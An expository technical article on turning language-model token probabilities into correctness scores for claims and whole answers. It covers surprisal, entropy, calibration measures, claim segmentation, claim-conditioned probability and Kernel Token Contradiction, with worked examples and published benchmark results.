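# Combining Token-Level Uncertainty into Judgments about Claims and Whole Answers

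## What the task is and the ideas it needs

A language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it computes how probable each possible continuation is. Recording these probabilities takes almost no extra work, so researchers have long tried to use them to detect likely mistakes. This work belongs to a field called uncertainty quantification, which gives a model's output a number for how far a reader can rely on it. The probabilities apply to individual words or parts of words, but a reader wants to know whether a statement is true or whether a page-long answer is safe to use. Using the probabilities to judge a statement or a whole answer requires several choices, and each rests on assumptions that can fail.

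### What a token probability measures

A token is the unit of text a language model writes in one step, often a word or part of a word. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the cycle. The model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one, for instance the most probable. It adds that token to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write as

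$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where x is the prompt, y the text and T the number of tokens in it. Products of many numbers below 1 shrink quickly, so it is often easier to work with surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a surprisal of 0.01, and a probability of 0.12 to one of 2.12. Surprisals add where probabilities multiply.

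Each factor in the formula is conditional on the earlier tokens, including any mistakes, so once a model has written the wrong city, the rest of the sentence can be highly probable given that city. The product is the probability of one exact string, so an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10". Liang and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 3,000 trivia questions from three models of seven or eight billion parameters. For 59 to 67 percent of the questions, depending on the model, some answers had the same meaning but different wording. A low probability may therefore mean only that there were several good ways to word the answer.

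A high probability also doesn't mean that a statement is true. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model which matches that distribution well must still produce plausible falsehoods. Their clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

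Multiple-choice questions are an exception. The whole answer is one letter, so no alternative wording takes a share of the probability, and the token's probability is close to the probability of the answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart of the 2023 model GPT-4 on such questions. Its probabilities agreed well with how often it was right after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. Free-text answers have the further problem that different wordings of the same answer share the probability.

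### Why the claim is the unit to judge

A claim is a part of an answer that can be checked as true or false by itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives the pattern "X was born in Y". A single token is too small to check, since "Leeds" alone is neither true nor false. A whole answer is usually too big, because it can mix correct and incorrect claims. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) imagine an answer with four claims, three of them correct. A reader given only a confidence of 0.7 for the whole answer cannot tell which sentence to distrust.

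Real answers often mix true and false claims. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used a small model with four billion parameters to write 50 biographies in English. The biographies averaged 12.7 claims each, of which 5.3 were correct. Stronger models do much better, but their errors also appear among true statements. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models current when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared, gives error rates for both claims and answers. For o3, 12.7 percent of claims were incorrect, and 22.0 percent of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent.

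Neither rate can be calculated from the other alone. An o3 answer contained roughly nine claims, so if errors had occurred independently, about 70 percent of answers would have contained at least one. The chart includes only major errors at the answer level, which explains some of the gap, and errors concentrated in a few answers may explain more.

Few methods that use token probabilities score claims. Liang and colleagues list dozens that score a token or a whole sequence, but only two that score claims. One of the two is claim-conditioned probability, which combines token probabilities within each claim. Any such method needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines token scores into one score for a claim, or claim scores into one score for an answer.

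### Two claims with nearly the same probability

In this invented example, each word counts as one token for simplicity. A model writes a short biography of a woman named Marsh. Claim A, "Marsh was born in Leeds in 1962", is false. Claim B, "She later moved to the coast", is true.

| Claim A (false) | Probability | Surprisal | Claim B (true) | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 0.99 | 0.01 | She | 0.97 | 0.03 |
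| was | 0.98 | 0.02 | later | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| born | 0.95 | 0.05 | moved | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| in | 0.99 | 0.01 | to | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Leeds | 0.35 | 1.05 | the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.11 | coast | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1962 | 0.12 | 2.12 | | | |
| **Product or sum** | **0.034** | **3.37** | **Product or sum** | **0.038** | **3.27** |

The two products, 0.12 and 0.15, are almost equal, so a monitor that used only them would treat the false claim and the true one alike. But the low probabilities fall on different kinds of words. In claim A they fall on the city and the year, the words that state the fact. In claim B the lowest falls on "later", which could be replaced with "then" or "eventually" and leave the claim true. This difference depends on what the words mean, so a method needs a source of information about meaning besides the products.

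### Ranking, calibration and a limit on errors

People want different things from a claim score. An editor with time to check ten claims out of a hundred wants the ten most likely to be wrong. A doctor deciding whether to act on one statement wants to know how likely it is to be right. A company that publishes answers without review may want a guarantee that errors stay below some rate. A score can work well for one of these purposes and fail for the others, so each purpose needs its own test.

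The editor needs a score that ranks wrong claims above correct ones, whatever its scale. Suppose a monitor flags every claim whose risk score passes a threshold. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct claims it flags, and its power is the share of wrong claims it flags. For example, a monitor that flags 5 of 100 correct claims and 60 of 100 wrong ones has a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 60 percent. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting power against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two wrong claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the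 wrong claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

On this measure, raw probability carries a little information about truth. Srey and colleagues scored true and false statements in eight languages with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They computed each statement's log-probability after a prompt announcing a factual statement and again after one announcing a non-factual statement. Alone, the two log-probabilities had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.60, while the difference between them reached 0.69. They explain that word frequency and surface form push both probabilities in the same direction, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels these effects. The gain fits the view that much of a raw probability reflects wording.

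The doctor needs calibration: agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of being right. Of all the claims that get a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n claims into M bins by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

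Here acc is the share of claims in bin B<sub>m</sub> that are correct, and conf is the mean stated confidence of all claims in that bin. Suppose 100 claims fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 claims with a mean confidence of 0.9, and 80 percent of them are correct. The second has 40 claims with a mean confidence of 0.6, and 65 percent of them are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

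A score that ranks claims well can be poorly calibrated, and vice versa. For example, a score that gives every claim the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct claims, has an ECE of zero but cannot rank one claim above another. In the English part of the experiment by Srey and colleagues, the negative log-probability of a statement had an AUROC of 0.725 and an ECE of 0.294. A score based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens, ranked far worse (0.557) but had a much lower ECE (0.126). Neither score is a probability, so the researchers rescaled both linearly to the range from 0 to 1, and some of the calibration error comes from this rescaling.

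Rescaling confidence scores to calibrate them does not improve how well they rank answers. Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, to confidence scores on trivia questions. The ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.010 for Mistral-7B but rose from 0.090 to 0.232 for GPT-4o. The AUROC stayed at 0.621 for Mistral-7B and 0.765 for GPT-4o.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) shows the opposite failure, in which confidence scores rank claims fairly well but their values are misleading. The paper studies confidence that models state in words or numbers, which is a different signal from token probability. Among 88 biography claims that the evidence could settle, the AUROC was 0.884, yet the false claims had a mean confidence of 0.83. Only five of the claims were false, so this example can't show how large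 the problem is.

Calibration also depends on the share of claims that are false. Srey and colleagues converted their contrast into a probability by assuming that true and false statements are equally common. When they varied the share of false statements between 10 and 90 percent, the ECE rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share lowered the ECE again without changing the ranking.

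The company needs an error limit, which is a guarantee about a procedure rather than about any one claim. It could limit, for example, the false alarm rate or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the items a procedure selects. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) sets a stricter target for a system in which several models draft an answer and another merges the drafts. It limits the probability that the final answer keeps any unsupported claim at all. A valid procedure can meet such a limit even with a poor score, but only by also discarding most of the correct claims. A score that ranks claims better lets the procedure keep more of the correct ones.

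Most published evidence concerns the editor's problem. Of the 146 papers on correctness that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 81 report only ranking measures. A high AUROC in one of those papers does not show that the probabilities are accurate or that the error rate stays within a set limit.

### Tests, p-values and e-values

Error limits usually come from hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement treated as true unless there is enough evidence against it. For example, the null hypothesis might be "claim A is correct", and the test would flag the claim only if its risk score is higher than those of almost all correct claims.

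A p-value puts the strength of that evidence on a common scale. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at most t is no greater than t, for every t between 0 and 1. If 2 percent of correct claims have a risk score at least as high as claim A's, claim A has a p-value of 0.02. A monitor that flags every claim with a p-value of 0.05 or less has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

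An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, and large values are evidence against the null. If the null hypothesis is that a claim is correct, an e-value is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the claim. Suppose the bet pays 20 dollars if the claim's risk score falls in the top 5 percent of scores for correct claims, and nothing otherwise. It pays one dollar on average when the claim is correct, and a 20-dollar payout is an e-value of 20. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that an e-value reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

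The chance that a claim is correct depends partly on how common wrong claims are, which a p-value does not account for. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the claim has a 2 percent chance of being correct. Suppose a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 60 percent checks 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong. It flags 60 wrong claims and 45 correct ones, so 43 percent of the claims it flags are correct.

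A token probability is not a p-value either. The year in claim A has a probability of 0.12, but that does not mean that only 12 percent of correct claims contain a token that improbable. Correct claims may often contain such tokens, and "later" in claim B is nearly as improbable. Measuring how often correct claims contain them requires a calibration set, a collection of labelled claims or answers held back to set thresholds or convert scores.

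### The steps in order

1. Divide the answer into claims, and match each claim to the tokens that express it.
2. Score each token, by its surprisal or by something closer to the meaning of the word.
3. Combine the token scores into one score for the claim with an aggregation rule.
4. Calibrate that score on labelled claims, so that it becomes a probability, a p-value or a threshold with a known error rate.
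5. Judge the answer from the results for its claims, and decide whether to deliver it, correct it or hold it back.
6. Test the whole procedure on labelled answers that played no part in building it, with a measure that fits the purpose: AUROC for ranking, calibration error for probabilities, and the observed error rate for a promised limit.

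## Dividing an answer into claims and matching tokens to them

Before combining token scores, one must decide what counts as a claim and which tokens belong to it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) treats a claim as a set of token positions and multiplies the probabilities at those positions only. The positions need not be adjacent, and two claims can share some of them. The choice of positions determines how many scores go into the claim and what a "wrong" label refers to.

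### Sentences, atomic facts, segments and entities

| Unit | Cost of dividing the answer | Link to the original tokens | What an error label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Almost none | Exact | The whole sentence, often several facts |
| Atomic fact rewritten by a model | At least one more round of generation | Needs matching, which can fail | One fact |
| Contiguous segment | Almost none with fixed rules | Exact | A phrase, read in context |
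| Named entity | A tagger or a second model | Exact if copied from the text | A name, date or place |

Ordinary software can split an answer into sentences, and every sentence consists of tokens that the model wrote. But a sentence often states several facts, and one error makes the whole sentence count as wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers by sentence and by claim, with about five claims to a sentence. In biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72 percent of the claims were correct but only 46 percent of the sentences were. The best claim-level score had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the best sentence-level score. Those scores came from comparisons with other sampled answers, so the gap may differ for token probabilities.

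An atomic fact is a short statement with one piece of information, usually written by a second model that reads the answer. Atomic facts allow the most precise labels, but splitting an answer into them can remove context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The fragment "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the date and the exclusion, so a checker may compare it with the wrong figure. If the claim keeps both details, a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), however, a checking model accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

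Liu and colleagues attach the date and the exclusion to the core statement as qualifiers and label each one separately. They compared the resulting scores with human scores for 157 biographies. With their largest Qwen model as the checker, the mean absolute error was 0.082, slightly lower than the 0.090 for a method that keeps each claim and its modifiers as one unit.

A contiguous segment is a run of neighbouring tokens, cut from the answer without rewriting. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) uses a program with fixed rules to make these cuts. The program starts a new segment at each punctuation mark or stopword, a common word such as "in" or "was". Several of these in a row start only one segment. Claim A about Marsh becomes "Marsh", "was born", "in Leeds" and "in 1962". Every token falls into exactly one segment, so matching cannot fail. However, segments are claims only in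 a loose sense. For example, "in 1962" is not a statement, so whoever labels it must read the question and the rest of the answer.

Named entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, also keep their token boundaries. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors on entities because a detector can classify an entity as soon as it appears, before the sentence ends. They argue that wrong claims typically contain a fabricated or misused entity. But entity labels fit some errors badly. If Marsh worked at a library in Leeds but did not found it, "Marsh founded the library in Leeds" contains only correct names, and the mistake is in the verb.

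Entity labels can also be unreliable. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to find entities and check them by web search. Its labels agreed with a human's on 84 percent of 50 entities. In a test with 904 planted errors, it found 81 percent but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

### Matching claims to tokens

Suppose a second model rewrites the two sentences about Marsh as three facts: "Marsh was born in Leeds", "Marsh was born in 1962" and "Marsh moved to the coast".

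**One token in several claims.** The tokens "Marsh was born" belong to both facts about her birth. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) allows this overlap. When its method highlights doubtful text for a reader, it leaves a token unmarked if the token belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) describes a trained classifier that judges one claim at a time and receives a marker on each token showing whether it belongs to that claim, so the same token can count as inside one claim and outside the next. *Gaokerena* (2026) describes training labels that mark a token as part of a false claim, a true claim or no claim. If each token gets only one such label, a word shared by a true and a false claim cannot be labeled consistently.

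Overlap between claims also affects the score for the whole answer. From a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there, the method of Liu and colleagues may extract one fact for each trophy, both including "played for Corinthians". The two facts then contain four items but only three distinct pieces of information, so the method counts the repeated item once. Shared tokens cause a similar problem, because a low probability for "born" makes both facts about Marsh's birth look risky, and their scores are not independent evidence.

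*LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) uses an extraction prompt that has the model replace pronouns with the names they stand for. "She later moved to the coast" then becomes a claim about Marsh, although the answer gives her name only in an earlier sentence. A program that searches the answer for "Marsh" will pick up that earlier token, whose probability of 0.99 reflects how predictable the name was at the start of the biography and has little to do with who moved to the coast. Matching the name to "She" at least takes a probability from the right sentence.

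The second model may write a claim using words that are not in the original answer, such as "birthplace" in "Marsh's birthplace is Leeds", and these words have no token probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the claims, then looked for each claim's words in the original answer. For Vicuna 13B, about 5 percent of claims did not match, because GPT-4 declined to respond or used new words. They left those claims out of the evaluation, but a monitor in use cannot leave them out because a reader still needs a verdict on them.

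Asking the second model to quote the answer makes matching easier, but small differences in the quotation remain. *BALTO* (2026), which presents a training method for reducing false statements, describes a program that first searches for the exact text, then ignores formatting marks, then ignores spaces, and finally ignores formatting, spaces and punctuation together. The program then selects every token that overlaps the matched characters. If it cannot isolate the wrong words, it selects the whole claim, which keeps the claim in the data but adds tokens unrelated to the error.

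When a word is split into several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. For example, a model may write "happiness" as "happi" and "ness", with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.98. The surprisals are then 0.92 and 0.02, which add up to 0.94. Averaging them would give 0.47 and make the model seem much surer of the word than it was. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) aligns the tokens of two models that split words differently, and sums the log-probabilities because an average would depend on how many tokens each word is split into.

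The error may also be in only one token. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. One answer in MUCH gives a wrong price of $1,699, which the model wrote as the four tokens "$", "1", "," and "699". A correct price could also contain the dollar sign and the comma, so any rule for calling those two tokens wrong would be arbitrary. Dentan and colleagues therefore label segments instead of tokens.

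### The MUCH benchmark and the cost of monitoring

MUCH is a public test set of 4,873 short answers with 20,751 labelled segments, in English, French, Spanish and German. Four models with three to eight billion parameters each wrote the answers to factual questions. Dentan and colleagues released 24 logits for each token, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities, so other researchers can test a new token score without generating the answers again.

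GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled every segment with the help of a Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all its segments. This made the labels cleaner but the test easier. The full collection had 6,448 answers and 34,145 segments. The discarded answers averaged 8.5 segments and the remaining ones 4.3, so long answers, where a reader most needs help, are scarce in MUCH. Sixty percent of the answers in MUCH contain at least one wrong segment, and in those answers half the segments are wrong on average.

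Dentan and colleagues argue that researchers should report a monitor's running time, including the time spent dividing the text, as a share of the time the model takes to write the answer. A second model that writes out all the claims needs at least as much computation as the original answer. Fadeeva and colleagues found that claim-conditioned probability, which uses a language-comparison model to judge alternative words, took 8 percent longer than plain probability, not counting the time to extract and match the claims.

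On MUCH, dividing all the answers took 6 seconds, or 0.2 percent of the estimated generation time. Scoring with plain token probability added 0.3 percent and gave an AUROC of 0.73. An adapted version of claim-conditioned probability added 124 percent and raised the AUROC only to 0.77. The added time depends heavily on the implementation. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) later tested a new token score in *Kernel Token Contradiction*. It added 5.6 percent on an ordinary processor, while versions of claim-conditioned probability with a similar AUROC added 46 percent on a graphics processor.

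### HalluEntity and the problem of flagging too much

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity test set from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. An earlier project, FActScore, had split these biographies into atomic facts and labelled each one true or false. The researchers used GPT-4o to map the labels back onto the text, and people corrected the results. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date was right and the place wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as wrong.

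Here, "entity" means any meaningful unit, including words such as "he" and "on". The set has 18,785 entities, about 120 per biography. They average 1.63 words, and 15 percent are wrong.

Yeh and colleagues averaged token scores within each entity and picked the threshold that best balanced power (the share of wrong entities that are flagged) and precision (the share of flagged entities that are wrong). With probabilities from Llama3-8B, surprisal had an AUROC of 0.57, a power of 74 percent and a precision of 18 percent, which imply a false alarm rate of roughly 60 percent. Claim-conditioned probability did no better. Its power was 100 percent and its precision 15 percent, the same as flagging every entity. The best method, Focus, relies mainly on names and other content words and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. It had an AUROC of 0.78 but a precision of only 38 percent.

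One cause is position. Models tend to grow more confident as a sentence goes on, but errors become more common. In HalluEntity, the error rate was 9 percent in the first six words and 36 percent in the last six. Names are another cause, because they often have low probabilities even when they are correct.

The test's design probably adds to the problem, because ChatGPT wrote the text but the probabilities came from other models, which might have worded it differently or learned different facts. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this kind of test for that reason. HalluEntity is therefore good evidence that using another model's probabilities flags too many entities, but weaker evidence about a model that scores its own text.

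### Choosing the unit

Changing the unit changes both how many tokens a monitor combines and the share of units that are wrong. Suppose the city in claim A is right and only the year is wrong.

| Unit | Units in the sentence | Tokens in the wrong unit | Total surprisal of the wrong unit | Share of units that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 7 | 3.37 | 1 of 1 |
| Atomic fact | 2 | 5 | 2.31 | 1 of 2 |
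| Segment | 4 | 2 | 2.23 | 1 of 4 |
| Named entity | 3 | 1 | 2.12 | 1 of 3 |

The year accounts for most of the surprisal in every row, but a monitor that flags totals above 3 would catch the error only when it scores the full sentence. A threshold chosen for one unit therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

The share of wrong units also changes a monitor's precision. At the error rates that Bouchard and colleagues found for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the monitor in the earlier example, with a power of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, would have a precision of 82 percent on claims and 93 percent on sentences. Smaller units also lead to more false alarms per answer. The average HalluEntity biography has about 102 correct entities, so a false alarm rate of 5 percent would produce about five false alarms.

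A team can choose its unit as follows:

1. Start from what the reader will do with the verdict. Someone who wants to delete or correct single facts needs atomic facts, while an editor who rereads whole sentences needs only sentences.
2. If the monitor must run while the model is writing, use segments or entities. Use rewritten facts only if there is time for another model to produce them.
3. Write down the matching rules for shared tokens, pronouns and split words. Count the claims that fail to match, and decide in advance what verdict they get.
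4. Have two people label a small sample independently. If they often disagree about what is wrong, change the unit or the instructions before collecting more labels.
5. Measure the average number of tokens per unit and the share of units that are wrong. After any change of unit, measure both again and refit every threshold and calibration curve.

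## Choosing a score for each token

After matching tokens to a claim, a team needs a score for each token. The simplest scores, surprisal and entropy, use only the model's probabilities. Newer scores also use information about meaning, so that they rise with uncertainty about facts but not about wording.

### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote. Entropy also takes in the tokens it could have written instead. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of candidate i, the entropy at that position is

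$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is the average surprisal if the model sampled the token at the same position many times. It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and ln n when n candidates share it equally.

Both scores mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Take "1962" in the false claim A about Marsh and "later" in the true claim B, and suppose these were the eight leading candidates at each position:

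| After "Marsh was born in Leeds in" | Probability | Relation to "1962" | After "She" | Probability | Relation to "later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.12 | same | later | 0.15 | same |
| 1961 | 0.10 | contradicts | then | 0.12 | same |
| 1963 | 0.09 | contradicts | eventually | 0.10 | same |
| 1958 | 0.07 | contradicts | subsequently | 0.05 | same |
| 1965 | 0.05 | contradicts | never | 0.01 | contradicts |
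| the | 0.08 | neutral | was | 0.09 | neutral |
| March | 0.06 | neutral | studied | 0.06 | neutral |
| Yorkshire | 0.05 | neutral | worked | 0.05 | neutral |

The surprisals are 2.12 for "1962" and 1.90 for "later". If we rescale the eight probabilities in each list to sum to 1, the entropies are 2.03 and 1.92. So neither score separates the two words well, even though the first list is mostly competing years and the second is mostly synonyms and other ways to continue the biography.

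In practice, the two scores perform about equally. Fadeeva and colleagues compared the highest token entropy in each claim with the product of the claim's token probabilities. They tested four models writing English biographies. For each model, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.01, and all were between 0.53 and 0.64.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues introduced claim-conditioned probability in 2024 to filter out uncertainty that has no bearing on truth. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. In the first, a model spreads probability over different claims it could make next, such as the year of Marsh's birth or the county Leeds is in. In the second, it spreads probability over different words for the same thing, such as "later" and "then". In the third, which is the only kind that suggests the claim may be wrong, it spreads probability over different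 answers to the same question, such as 1961 and 1962.

The method works as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable words at a position, including the one the model wrote. If a word consists of several tokens, let the model complete it.
2. Put each alternative in place of the written word, and cut the text off there.
3. Compare each new text with the original using a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
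4. Treat an alternative that entails the original as having the same meaning. Treat one that contradicts it as a different answer to the same question. Drop the neutral ones, which begin some other claim.
5. Divide the probability of the words with the same meaning by the probability of all the words that remain:

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{entail}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{entail}} p_i + \sum_{\text{contradict}} p_i}.$$

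No other word has the same meaning as "1962", which has a probability of 0.12. The four other years add 0.31, so the ratio is 0.12 / 0.43 = 0.28. For "later", the four words with the same meaning add up to 0.42, and "never" adds 0.01, so the ratio is 0.42 / 0.43 = 0.98. The two words had almost the same raw probability, but by this ratio only "1962" looks doubtful.

If each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim, the ratio is the probability of the meaning the model wrote, given the kind of claim it is making. The order of the comparison also matters. If the model wrote "art", "painting" should count as the same meaning, because anyone who studied painting studied art. If it wrote "painting", "art" should count as neutral and be left out of the ratio.

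Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people, using FActScore's automatic verdicts as labels. For claims by Vicuna 13B, the AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the plain product of probabilities. The gain was 0.07 for two other open models and 0.04 for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose interface supplied only five alternatives. Noisy labels probably lowered these figures, since FActScore agreed with human annotators on only 77 of 100 sampled claims. With the human labels for that sample, the AUROC was 0.78 for the method and 0.67 for the plain product. The gains were smaller on MUCH, and there was no gain on HalluEntity, where the probabilities came from a different model.

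The AUROC depended on how much text the inference model was given. It was 0.66 with only the claim's own words up to the position in question, 0.64 with the word alone, and 0.59 with everything in the sentence up to that position. The last score was lower because the two texts being compared had so much in common that the inference model labelled most alternatives as entailed.

The evidence on small inference models conflicts. Fadeeva and colleagues replaced a model of 350 million parameters with one of 22 million without losing performance, and the added running time fell from 8 to 3 percent. But when Dentan and colleagues used a small model, the AUROC dropped from as much as 0.69 to about 0.57. This may be because claim-conditioned probability needs three labels and their small model, judging by its name, gives only two.

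The method gives function words such as "in" and "was" a score of 1, meaning no uncertainty. This raised the AUROC by 0.03, but standard lists of function words include "not", so the method can miss uncertainty about whether something happened at all. It also can't catch an error that the model gave a high probability. "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators marked as false, had an uncertainty of only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a true claim about Heisenberg's appointment as director of the Max Planck Institute had an uncertainty of 1.0.

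### Kernel Token Contradiction

Running an inference model on every alternative takes time. In Kernel Token Contradiction, Dentan and colleagues replace it with statistics about neighbouring words. They split Wikipedia into the model's own tokens and count which tokens most often come directly before or after each one. Tokens that share their most frequent neighbours can fill the same place in a sentence, as "699" and "499" can in a price, so the method treats them as contradictory. For tokens i and j with sets of frequent neighbours N<sub>i</sub> and N<sub>j</sub>, the compatibility is

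$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{\min(|N_i|, |N_j|)}.$$

The best settings used only the three to five most frequent neighbours. If one token is the beginning of the other, the compatibility is 1, because the model may write the rest of the word in the next step.

Synonyms can also fill the same place in a sentence, so it isn't obvious that this works. The researchers tested it on word pairs compiled by a language model. Synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" had an average compatibility of 0.86, while related words that exclude each other, such as "France" and "Germany", averaged 0.57. The results varied a lot by topic. Pairs of months averaged 0.24, but pairs of animals averaged 0.83, almost as high as synonyms. The statistics should therefore detect uncertainty between March and April much better than uncertainty between two animals.

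The method then combines compatibility with probability. It treats the 24 most probable candidates as points in a network, linked more strongly the more compatible they are. If the matrix A holds the link strengths, and the diagonal matrix D holds each candidate's total link strength, then

$$\kappa = e^{-\tau (D - A)}$$

describes how far heat placed on one candidate would spread to the others in a time τ. A matrix like κ, which records how similar each pair of items is, is called a kernel. With the candidates' probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix Π, the combined kernel and the score are

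$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2} \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2}}{\text{trace}(\Pi^{1/2} \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2})}, \qquad \text{score} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where the λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of M. This is the entropy formula again, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities.

Suppose two candidates have a probability of 0.5 each and the other 22 have almost none. If all the candidates contradict each other, no heat spreads, the eigenvalues are the original probabilities, and the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If all are fully compatible and τ is 0.3, the two main eigenvalues become 0.99 and 0.01, and the score falls to 0.05. But if only the two likely candidates are compatible with each other, the score is still 0.65. So the score for a harmless choice between two synonyms depends heavily on how compatible the 22 unlikely candidates are with them.

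Dentan and colleagues tested the score on 698 human-labelled answers by 16 models in four languages. They focused on strict thresholds, which catch at most 20 percent of the wrong claims. Over that range, the score's precision averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best version of claim-conditioned probability, and it was higher under all four aggregation rules they tried. Over all thresholds, claim-conditioned probability did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.68.

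The new score's lead in precision may not carry over to other data, because the researchers picked the best of 30 settings on the same 698 answers. When they applied the eight best settings to 4,673 other answers, both methods had a precision of 0.94 in that range, though this second test is less exact because it used automatic labels.

Its advantage in speed is clearer. It adds 5.6 percent to generation time and needs no graphics processor. Without a graphics processor, versions of claim-conditioned probability with a similar AUROC added at least 369 percent. The version with a precision of 0.69 added 72 percent even with a graphics processor.

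Most of the new score's value comes from the probabilities. The area under the full precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of wrong claims caught, was 0.45 for the probabilities alone, 0.40 for the compatibility network alone, and 0.48 for the two combined.

### The first wrong token carries most of the signal

A false phrase often runs over several tokens, and they don't all carry the same information. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this with RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. Human annotators had marked each span that the document contradicted or did not support. Snel and Oh used answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. Each model's answers contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

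The study compared the tokens at each position within a span with all the unmarked tokens. For entropy, the AUROC was close to 0.8 at the first token of a span and only slightly above 0.5 at later ones. This pattern held for all four models, although the result for the first token varied widely from one answer to another. The drop after the first token is expected because each token's probability is conditional on any earlier mistake.

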